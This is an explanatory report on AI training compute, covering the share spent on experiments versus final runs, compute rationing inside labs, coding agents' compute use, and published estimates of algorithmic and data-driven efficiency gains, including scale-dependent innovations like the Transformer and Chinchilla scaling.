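Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Nvidia's H800, the chip assumed in this estimate, peaks at about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Utilisation is much lower and less certain for reinforcement learning (RL). Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The same RL run would cost about twice as much or more under the appendix's assumption.

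MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. That figure is too low because the total still includes the research that went into them. A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since it can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's share fits that explanation but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

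All three estimates measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between tests. If experiments got half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that took 10% of spending would account for 18% of the FLOP.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, directly counted the GPU-hours used for OLMo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Final runs took 1.49 million of the 8.34 million hours, and experiments, tuning and failed runs took the rest. The total excludes another 4.9 million hours that the institute used to generate training data on a different type of chip. Morrison and colleagues write that counting FLOP instead of GPU-hours would widen the gap between final runs and development. But it would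 narrow the gap if experiments run at lower utilisation than final runs.

The final runs took 31.5% of the compute for pre-training, 7% to 9% for reinforcement learning, and only 2.5% for choosing data mixtures and for mid-training, a later stage on selected text. When Morrison and colleagues measured earlier OLMo models, development had taken only about half of the total compute. They attribute the increase to the greater number of stages, each with its own settings and choices to test. During reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the weights were idle about 75% of the time because they had to wait for other chips to generate attempts at the problems.

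The Moshi logs come closest to showing the whole path from idea to release. Design and tuning took 71% of the compute, ablations and safety analyses 11%, and debugging and failed runs almost 14%. More than 40% of the runs failed, but most of those were small. As in the data-mixture study, a few large runs used most of the compute, with 13% of the runs taking 89%.

Final training took a much smaller share of compute when the work was novel. It took 15.5% of the compute for Moshi's text component, a fairly standard language model, but only 3.9% for pre-training the main speech model, which worked in a new way. López-Rauhut and colleagues think the overall share was unusually low partly because Kyutai was a new lab building everything from scratch. A lab that mostly refines a known method can probably spend a larger share on final runs than one looking for a new method.

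The OpenAI figure is also getting old. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The 10% share dates from before most of OpenAI's expansion of reinforcement learning and before its researchers used coding agents heavily, so it could be quite different now.

### What published innovations took to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pre-training innovations, which can't be worked out from total spending. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He chose innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers published extensive details. For each innovation, he added up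 the FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, and noted how powerful the hardware was.

Many of the 36 innovations took very little compute by current standards. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 could now do that much computation in little more than a day. Half of the innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP. The one that used the most, a method that trains models to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/1,300 of Grok 4's training compute.

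Nine innovations needed almost no FLOP. Most of them reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so researchers only had to check that it ran faster, without training a model. Some still needed many chips at once. One method of dividing a model among processors used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s, but the total computation was negligible.

Barnett asked what would have happened if a government had capped the compute available to researchers. Either a cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100s per developer would have ruled out only about half of the innovations he studied. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

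The conclusion looks weaker for recent work. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), faster than chips were getting cheaper. A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed half of the full list but none of the eight innovations from 2024. Barnett notes that if the trend continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and fairly low caps could then slow progress.

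The effect of a cap also depends heavily on how it works. Under one of Barnett's examples, a budget of 10²¹ FLOP a month, the Transformer paper's experiments would have used 4% of one month's budget, while the experiments on predicting several tokens at once would have taken 32 years.

Several omissions make innovation seem to need less compute than it does. The study counts only published experiments, without failed attempts or preliminary work. In the *LinMix* project, for example, the reported experiments took about 34,000 GPU-hours, while the whole project took about 51,000. Barnett also leaves out later tests at larger scale, which he says often need much more compute than the original research. Before using an idea in Llama 3, Meta had to know that it worked in a model thousands of times larger than the one in the original paper. The sample also excludes post-training and anything that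 closed labs kept secret.

However, the researchers did not have to economise, so the amount of compute they used is not the minimum they needed. Under a cap, they could have trained smaller models, stopped unpromising runs earlier or looked for different ideas. Counting innovations also treats the Transformer as equal to a minor speed-up, so losing half of the list could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress. The study is good evidence that useful ideas can start with little compute, but much weaker evidence that a lab could turn them into a frontier model with equally little compute.

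### Rationing inside labs

When compute is scarce, a lab has to decide which experiments not to run. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a 2026 Bloomberg story published in the Los Angeles Times, gives an example. In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, then in Google's AI lab, noticed that the company's Gemini model could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He wanted to build models that understood images better but concluded that he could not get enough compute for it at Google, so he left and founded a start-up, Elorian, to do the work there.

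Researchers at Google Brain, one of the two labs Google merged in 2023, used to receive credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand. Some pooled their credits, or used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Google still sets aside some compute for individual researchers, but Dai said this amount shrinks when the company trains a large model. In 2024, one of these training runs led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. Dai also said researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini.

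Even senior researchers can lose compute to other projects. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, reports these events but does not establish that the cut caused his departure. It also reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal allocation process to favour projects he considers important.

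Google says it has a rigorous process that balances customers' needs against long-term research. Most of the public complaints come from people who left. Several of them now run competing companies and may have an interest in making Google look slow. But they agree that researchers had experiments they wanted to run and could not. If a lab ranks its projects well, the ones it drops are the least valuable, so 10% more compute would speed up its progress by less than 10%.

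Labs don't always rank competing uses of compute well. Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind in 2024 partly because he thought it was giving too little compute to post-training. He and his co-founder believed that reinforcement learning would be the next frontier, and within a year the industry was scaling it up.

Chips that a lab takes away from one use rarely stay idle, because other projects are always waiting for them. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed in *Research acceleration*. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop.

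### AI agents as a new use of research compute

Research agents now compete for the same chips. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of compute used to run models that write code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.1%, it had reached 10%. OpenAI acknowledged that this growth does not directly measure research progress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

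Agents' token use grew only about 22-fold over the same period. If both figures cover the same work and OpenAI's total compute did not shrink, compute per token rose at least 4.5-fold, perhaps because researchers switched to larger models.

Researchers' use of inference has kept growing. By mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay. In October the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to the November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. At $2 an hour each, 50 H100s could be rented for a full day for $2,400. The agents probably use less compute than that, because the price customers pay includes a profit margin.

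When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. This is a stated preference. It doesn't measure the agents' effect on research or show how far they can make up for scarce experiment compute.

Agents also run experiments themselves, and their work can free up compute as well as use it. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that drafts text for it to check. The resulting changes made text generation over 15% more efficient. Sol's other work, together with broader improvements to the low-level code that runs on the chips, cut the cost of serving models by 20%.

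Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record high in August 2026. The company's compute had also grown a lot, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit as agents remove other obstacles.

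## How fast algorithms and data improve, and how this is measured

Researchers can't observe software efficiency directly. A lab knows how many FLOP it used to train a model and how well the model does on tests, but it can't separately measure the quality of its algorithms and data. Researchers therefore estimate how much of a rise in capability comes from growth in training compute, and attribute the rest to software. Cunningham and colleagues compare this remainder to the Solow residual in economics, the part of a country's growth that extra workers and machines can't explain. Both residuals also include any errors in the other terms.

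Most estimates imply that better software cuts the training compute needed for a given result several-fold each year. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho collected the published estimates for a February 2026 essay in the organization's newsletter. Including error bars, they range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

### Two ways to calculate the residual

One way to measure improvement in algorithms and data is to fix a level of capability and track the least training compute needed to reach it. Suppose a score of 50 on some index required 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 and 4 × 10²² FLOP in 2025. The requirement fell 25-fold in two years, or fivefold a year.

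The other method fits a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time. Suppose the best model of 2025 used 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as the best model of 2023, and scores 74, a gain of 24 points. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points when the training method stays the same, compute accounts for 10 of those points, and software must have added the other 14. At 10 points per tenfold increase, adding 14 points through compute alone would take 10^1.4, or about 25, times as much compute. Software therefore had the same effect as a 25-fold increase in compute over two years, which is again fivefold a year.

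The answers match because the example uses the same slope at every scale. In practice the slope is uncertain, and the result is very sensitive to it, because a lower slope leaves more points to explain and makes each point worth more compute. With a slope of 15 points, compute explains 15 of the 24 points, and the other 9 are worth a factor of 4, or twofold a year. With a slope of 6, compute explains 6 points, and the other 18 are worth a factor of 1,000, or about 32-fold a year.

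### Estimates from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained 15 open-source image-recognition models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Software efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold growth a year.

As Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains, this kind of result depends on the target. An old method can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so new methods seem to save little. But it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard target, so new methods seem to save nearly all the compute. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.7 months. These rates are equivalent to threefold and more than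 200,000-fold reductions a year. Their preferred estimate, from a statistical model that doesn't depend on a single target, was a halving every nine months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the statistical method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text, and added time to the Chinchilla formula:

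L = (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

Here A and B are constants (A is not software efficiency), and t is the number of years since a reference date. As t grows, both penalties shrink even if developers add no parameters or text. The yearly growth rate is β_year/β for data efficiency and α_year/α for parameter efficiency. The sum of these two rates is the growth rate of software efficiency.

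Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three. They tested around 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best gave a similar median but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Extrapolating their rate over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from software, while training compute grew about a millionfold. No pair of models in their data shows a software gain close to that large.

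The Rosetta Stone paper of December 2025, by Ho and a different group of colleagues, replaced loss with a capability scale built from benchmarks. On this scale, the scores of Llama models rise 0.168 units for each natural-log unit of compute. With that slope fixed, frontier models' scores rose 0.297 units a year more than compute could explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so software efficiency grew about sixfold a year. The estimate is fourfold if the slope comes from Llama 2 alone and 20-fold if it comes from Llama 3.1.

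Later that month, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied the first method to models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines fell about 60-fold. MIRI forecast a more cautious 20-fold fall for the following year.

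Ho's best guess in his February 2026 essay was tenfold a year, covering all training, including post-training. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What is held fixed | Fall in compute needed per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7-fold | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
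| Rosetta Stone paper, 2025 | Score across many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across model families) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | 16-fold (median), 60-fold (weighted mean) | 2 to 200 (80%, around its forecast of 20) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Capability in general (a judgement) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The rising figures don't show that progress has accelerated, because the yardstick changed from row to row.

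### Why the estimates differ so much

MIRI's figure describes catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. Followers know that the goal is achievable, can often read how the leader got there, and can train on text that the leader's model wrote. A lab trying to go further than anyone else has none of these advantages, so the rate at the frontier is probably lower than the catch-up rate. The frontier rate is the one that matters for how soon new capabilities arrive, but it is harder to measure because it depends on how well an old method would have done with far more compute, and usually nobody has tried that.

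The data are also thin. In the full version of MIRI's post, the compute needed to reach a given score falls at rates from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score, and some of the trend lines rest on only two models. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, whose score Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with much less compute. That gap more plausibly reflects inefficient training at xAI than years of progress in a week. When a critic suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 were driving the result, MIRI's author removed both, which lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold a year and left the median at 16-fold. The critic still distrusted the method, but his own forecast for the next year implied a fall of about 13-fold.

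Developers don't disclose the training compute of many models, so many of the inputs are estimates. Errors in these estimates matter a lot when a method looks for the model trained with the least compute at each score, because it tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of MIRI's analysis gave a rate of improvement of about 200-fold a year, mainly because of a couple of wrong entries in Epoch AI's database.

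These measurements mostly leave out post-training. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covers only pre-training, and the later studies include some post-training gains but have little data on the compute used. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training improves threefold a year, without giving its reasoning. If pre-training methods also improve threefold a year and the two gains multiply, the total is ninefold, close to Ho's best guess.

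Some of the apparent saving in training compute also reappears as a higher cost of running the model. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, outperformed the older Qwen2.5-72B after about 7.5 months with a tenth of the training compute, a rate of 40-fold a year. But it is more expensive to use because it writes many more tokens per answer. (The base versions of the two models, which don't reason at length, perform about equally well, so the tenfold saving in training compute is not just an effect of longer answers.)

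Different methods have sometimes produced similar estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that fall between threefold and fourfold a year: Epoch AI's estimate, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate based on the falling price of running open models. Ho thinks it is probably not a coincidence that several approaches point to rapid progress. That is reasonable support for "several-fold a year", but the match between these three numbers adds little further support, because loss after pre-training and the price of using a model can improve at different rates.

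### Whitfill's objection

The formula in the 2024 study makes software quality depend only on the date, as if every lab used equally good methods at any given time. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that this could badly distort the result, because labs choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are.

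If the labs with the best methods also train on the most text, their models have a low loss for both reasons. The formula includes only the amount of text and the date, so fitting it attributes some of the effect of better methods to the text. As a result, β comes out too high and the estimated rate of progress, β_year / β, comes out too low. The bias runs the other way if labs with better methods use less text because they can beat their rivals without more.

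Whitfill tested this with simulated labs, using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45% a year. The standard method gave 16.5% when software quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much labs are assumed to differ, so the direction of the error is more informative than the exact figures.

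To investigate the actual direction of the bias, Whitfill compared two values of β. Experiments that varied the amount of data while keeping the method fixed gave about 0.37, but the 2024 study found about 0.04. If the experimental value is right, the study overstated the rate by a factor of about nine. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would reduce growth from threefold a year to 13% a year.

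Whitfill calls this a first pass, and nine is probably much too high. The experiments fitted a separate constant for the loss that no model can avoid. Ho and colleagues left this constant out of their preferred formula because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. Without it, a given percentage change in avoidable loss appears as a much smaller percentage change in total loss. This lowers β, but it should also lower β_year, so the ratio between them may barely change. Ho and colleagues report that adding the constant hardly affected their doubling times.

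The basic objection still stands, and Ho has called it potentially devastating for his own paper. The Rosetta Stone method avoids part of the problem by taking its slope from models that share a recipe, but that slope depends on only three Llama families. Whitfill's preferred remedy is experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm themselves.

### How much of the progress is better data

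If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that the design differences between the two models are large enough to account for a factor of a million. One possible explanation is that a few architectural changes save more compute at larger scales. Another is that most of the improvement came from data.

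The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gains credited to algorithms come from better training data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says is built and trained almost exactly like Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic (machine-written) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmark tests. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark covers those. He also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay experts to write questions and worked answers. Each took in around $1 billion, mostly from large AI labs as far as he could tell.

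Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, can save an especially large amount of training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than 30-fold excluding the compute used to train BERT, but training both models took 3% more compute than training BERT alone. Distillation therefore helps explain why catch-up is so fast, but it can't by itself take a lab beyond the best existing model.

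Millidge's argument was a judgement from experience, with little detailed evidence. He proposed testing it directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published a small version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

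At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, since adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But when measured in compute, the gains did not multiply to 44-fold (12 × 3.7). Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Estimating innovations one at a time and multiplying the results could therefore overstate total progress considerably.

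The evidence against Millidge comes mainly from studies that measure loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, accounts for 6,930-fold of the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 study, mostly with innovations that save more compute at larger scale. In an online discussion of Millidge's essay, one commenter noted that this leaves only a factor of about three for everything else, including data. One of the paper's co-authors replied that it makes no claim about what explains the rest, or about progress on anything other than loss.

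These findings are easier to reconcile given that they measure progress in different ways. Training on a million worked mathematics problems can greatly improve a model's benchmark scores without helping it much to predict Wikipedia articles. Better data could therefore explain much of the progress on benchmarks but little of the progress on loss. This would also help explain why estimates based on benchmarks are higher than the threefold figure. Some of that extra progress may come from data chosen to resemble the tests, but Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical, because models generalise to some extent.

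The 2024 study can't settle how much of the software gain comes from better data. It attributed most of the gain to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure could attribute it to more efficient use of parameters instead. Its formula also can't distinguish better text from a model that learns more from the same text. Ho thinks, with some reservations, that data quality accounts for most software progress. But several studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. On the other hand, better data is a good explanation for the recent year in which capabilities rose without much growth in training compute, since innovations that help only in larger runs would have contributed little.

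Patel and Han's result may not hold for frontier models either. Their largest runs used about 50 million times less compute than Grok 4, and they did not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Careful filtering helps small models a lot because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. A large model can absorb more text of mixed quality, and strict filtering may leave it with too little. Patel and Han also think better model designs mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits, and an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure that benefit.

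## Architectural advances that pay off only at scale

The small runs by Patel and Han would have shown almost no benefit from an innovation that mainly helps much larger models. Some of the most important advances in model design may be like that. If so, part of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas comes from a few old ones, which help more as developers apply them with more compute each year.

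### Parallel and steepening shifts

Suppose an old training method gains 10 points of capability for every tenfold increase in compute, and a new method scores 10 points higher at every scale. The new method then matches the old one with a tenth of the compute, whether the run is small or large.

Suppose instead that the new method gains 15 points per tenfold increase in compute and ties with the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP. At 10²² FLOP it is 10 points ahead, and the old method would need 10²³ FLOP to catch up, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10. At 10²⁴ FLOP the lead is 20 points and the gain is 100. Below 10²⁰ FLOP the new method is worse, and a lab that tested it only there would reject it. Such a method is called a scale-dependent innovation. Its compute-equivalent gain changes with compute, so a single number can describe the gain only at one scale.

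The same thing can happen with loss. If the avoidable loss falls as 1/C^α with the old method and as 1/C^β with the new one, where C is training compute, the gain is proportional to C^(β/α − 1). If the exponents are equal, the gain stays constant. If β is 10% larger than α, the gain grows by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, or by a factor of ten over ten orders of magnitude.

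In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues assumed parallel shifts but noted that the slope could have changed instead. Testing this would require comparing old and new methods at several compute budgets, which they left for later work. The Llama models they examined show no steepening, but there are too few to settle the matter.

The idea is older than these measurements. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computation were the most effective by a wide margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in researchers' own knowledge of the subject helped at first, but progress then levelled off, while methods that relied on search and learning kept improving as computation became cheaper. On this view, an insight matters most when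 it lets people use more compute. Sutton argued from history and did not measure how much any insight was worth.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, is the main attempt to measure scale dependence in language models. They compared the Transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer can access every earlier token directly.

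They first measured smaller changes by replacing one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Rotary position encoding, a newer way to represent each token's position, reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed loss 1.44-fold compared with the 2017 method. A newer activation function (the formula applied to each artificial neuron's output) reduced it 1.17-fold. Moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the model within a stable range reduced it 1.87-fold. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

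These gains did not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" with four components reverted to older versions. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should need 3.55 times less compute, but it needed only 1.33 times less. Including the switch from the LSTM, the total gain was 7.9-fold, compared with a predicted 21.7-fold. They suggest that old and new parts can be incompatible, like a Model T engine in a modern car, so putting back one old part at a time exaggerates what each new part contributed. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes the combined gains to 2.7-fold for the modern components and 5.9-fold for the total.

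All of these comparisons use a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with only about 10¹⁵ FLOP. To see what happens with more compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The largest run took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. They took 1.9 as the loss that no model can avoid and fitted these curves:

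LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

Modern Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the avoidable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The Transformer's scaling exponent is about 1.39 times the LSTM's, so the Transformer's compute advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute.

The Retro Transformer's exponent is 0.089, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as practically the same as the modern version's 0.093. But if this small difference is real, it would roughly double the modern version's advantage between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.

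### How much past progress this could explain

The other scale-dependent change is the switch to Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens, while the Chinchilla rule increases each about 3.2-fold. With the compute used to train Chinchilla, Kaplan's rule would give a model of about 810 billion parameters trained on only 120 billion tokens.

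Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from correcting this split. The gain is 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 14-fold at Chinchilla's scale. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule, though Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unknown. Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters, but under the rule it would have had about 720 billion for its compute. By the same loss formula, correcting Gopher's actual split gives about a fourfold gain, compared with 13-fold for a model that followed the rule exactly.

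They then extended all the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a notable model's training compute in 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88% of the logarithmic gain.

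The total of 3,360-fold is about half the 6,930-fold reported in an earlier version of the paper. The 2024 study of algorithmic progress implies a gain of 22,000-fold, about 6.5 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations or errors in the fitted exponents. In small runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the total gain is only 76-fold, even with generous allowances for data and other changes they did not test.

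If this account is right, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose developers invented nothing after the modern Transformer with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model runs for each token, and just trained larger versions every year. Algorithmic efficiency would still appear to grow by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, because more compute widens the gap between the two curves. If the gain from mixture-of-experts is constant, it would not grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

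### Why the extrapolation is fragile

Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips two generations older than the H100. The researchers extrapolate from their largest runs to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises this because scale dependence could itself change with scale. The frontier is even further away, since Chinchilla already used about 45 times as much compute as the extrapolation's endpoint.

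Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain when it is extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of making the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger. When they hold the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they hold the curves' coefficients fixed instead, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but this also changes the predicted losses within the range they tested. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in both tests, so the claim that a few innovations dominate is better supported than the figure of 3,360.

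The comparison used one standard LSTM design with a single layer. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers, which did worse at every size they tested, but they left out later LSTM variants. Researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers well, and little comparable research exists for LSTMs. Such work might have raised the exponent and narrowed the gap. On the other hand, the comparison used contexts of only 128 tokens, which may have hidden some of the LSTM's difficulty with longer text.

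Researchers also disagree about whether architecture can change the exponent at all. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesizes that broad features of language models and their data fix the exponent, including the step that turns the model's scores into probabilities. Architecture would then change only the coefficient, producing a parallel shift. The LSTM result is hard to reconcile with this unless poor tuning or scaling explains the LSTM's shallower curve. But experiments in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) indicate that changes to a model's depth, such as passing text through the same layers repeatedly, can improve the exponent.

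Finally, the reconstruction mostly leaves out data and post-training. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments with different datasets, even though researchers generally think data helps determine the exponent. They cite a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the study claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. The reconstruction also stops in 2023, before large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

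### Evidence on other innovations

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated the gains from several innovations using results in earlier papers. For the Transformer, it compared translation models. The best earlier English-to-German system, which combined several models, took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A small Transformer beat it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the compute. For English to French, a larger Transformer matched a similar combination with about a fiftieth of the compute. The estimated gain is therefore 20- to 50-fold, below the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017.

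The gain from mixture-of-experts is less certain. Sanderson and colleagues put it at 7-fold to 11-fold. The upper figure comes from comparing the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which also differed in their chips and in other methods. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. If the gain were 7-fold at the endpoint of Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, and the gains multiplied, the total would rise from 3,360-fold to about 11,800-fold, leaving less than a factor of two unexplained.

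Sanderson and colleagues also trained their own models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A value below 1 in the table means a change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
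| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation is the stabilising step mentioned above. FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data. It saved hardly any FLOP but cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Multi-query attention saves memory when a trained model generates text, and sparse attention links each token to only some of the earlier ones.

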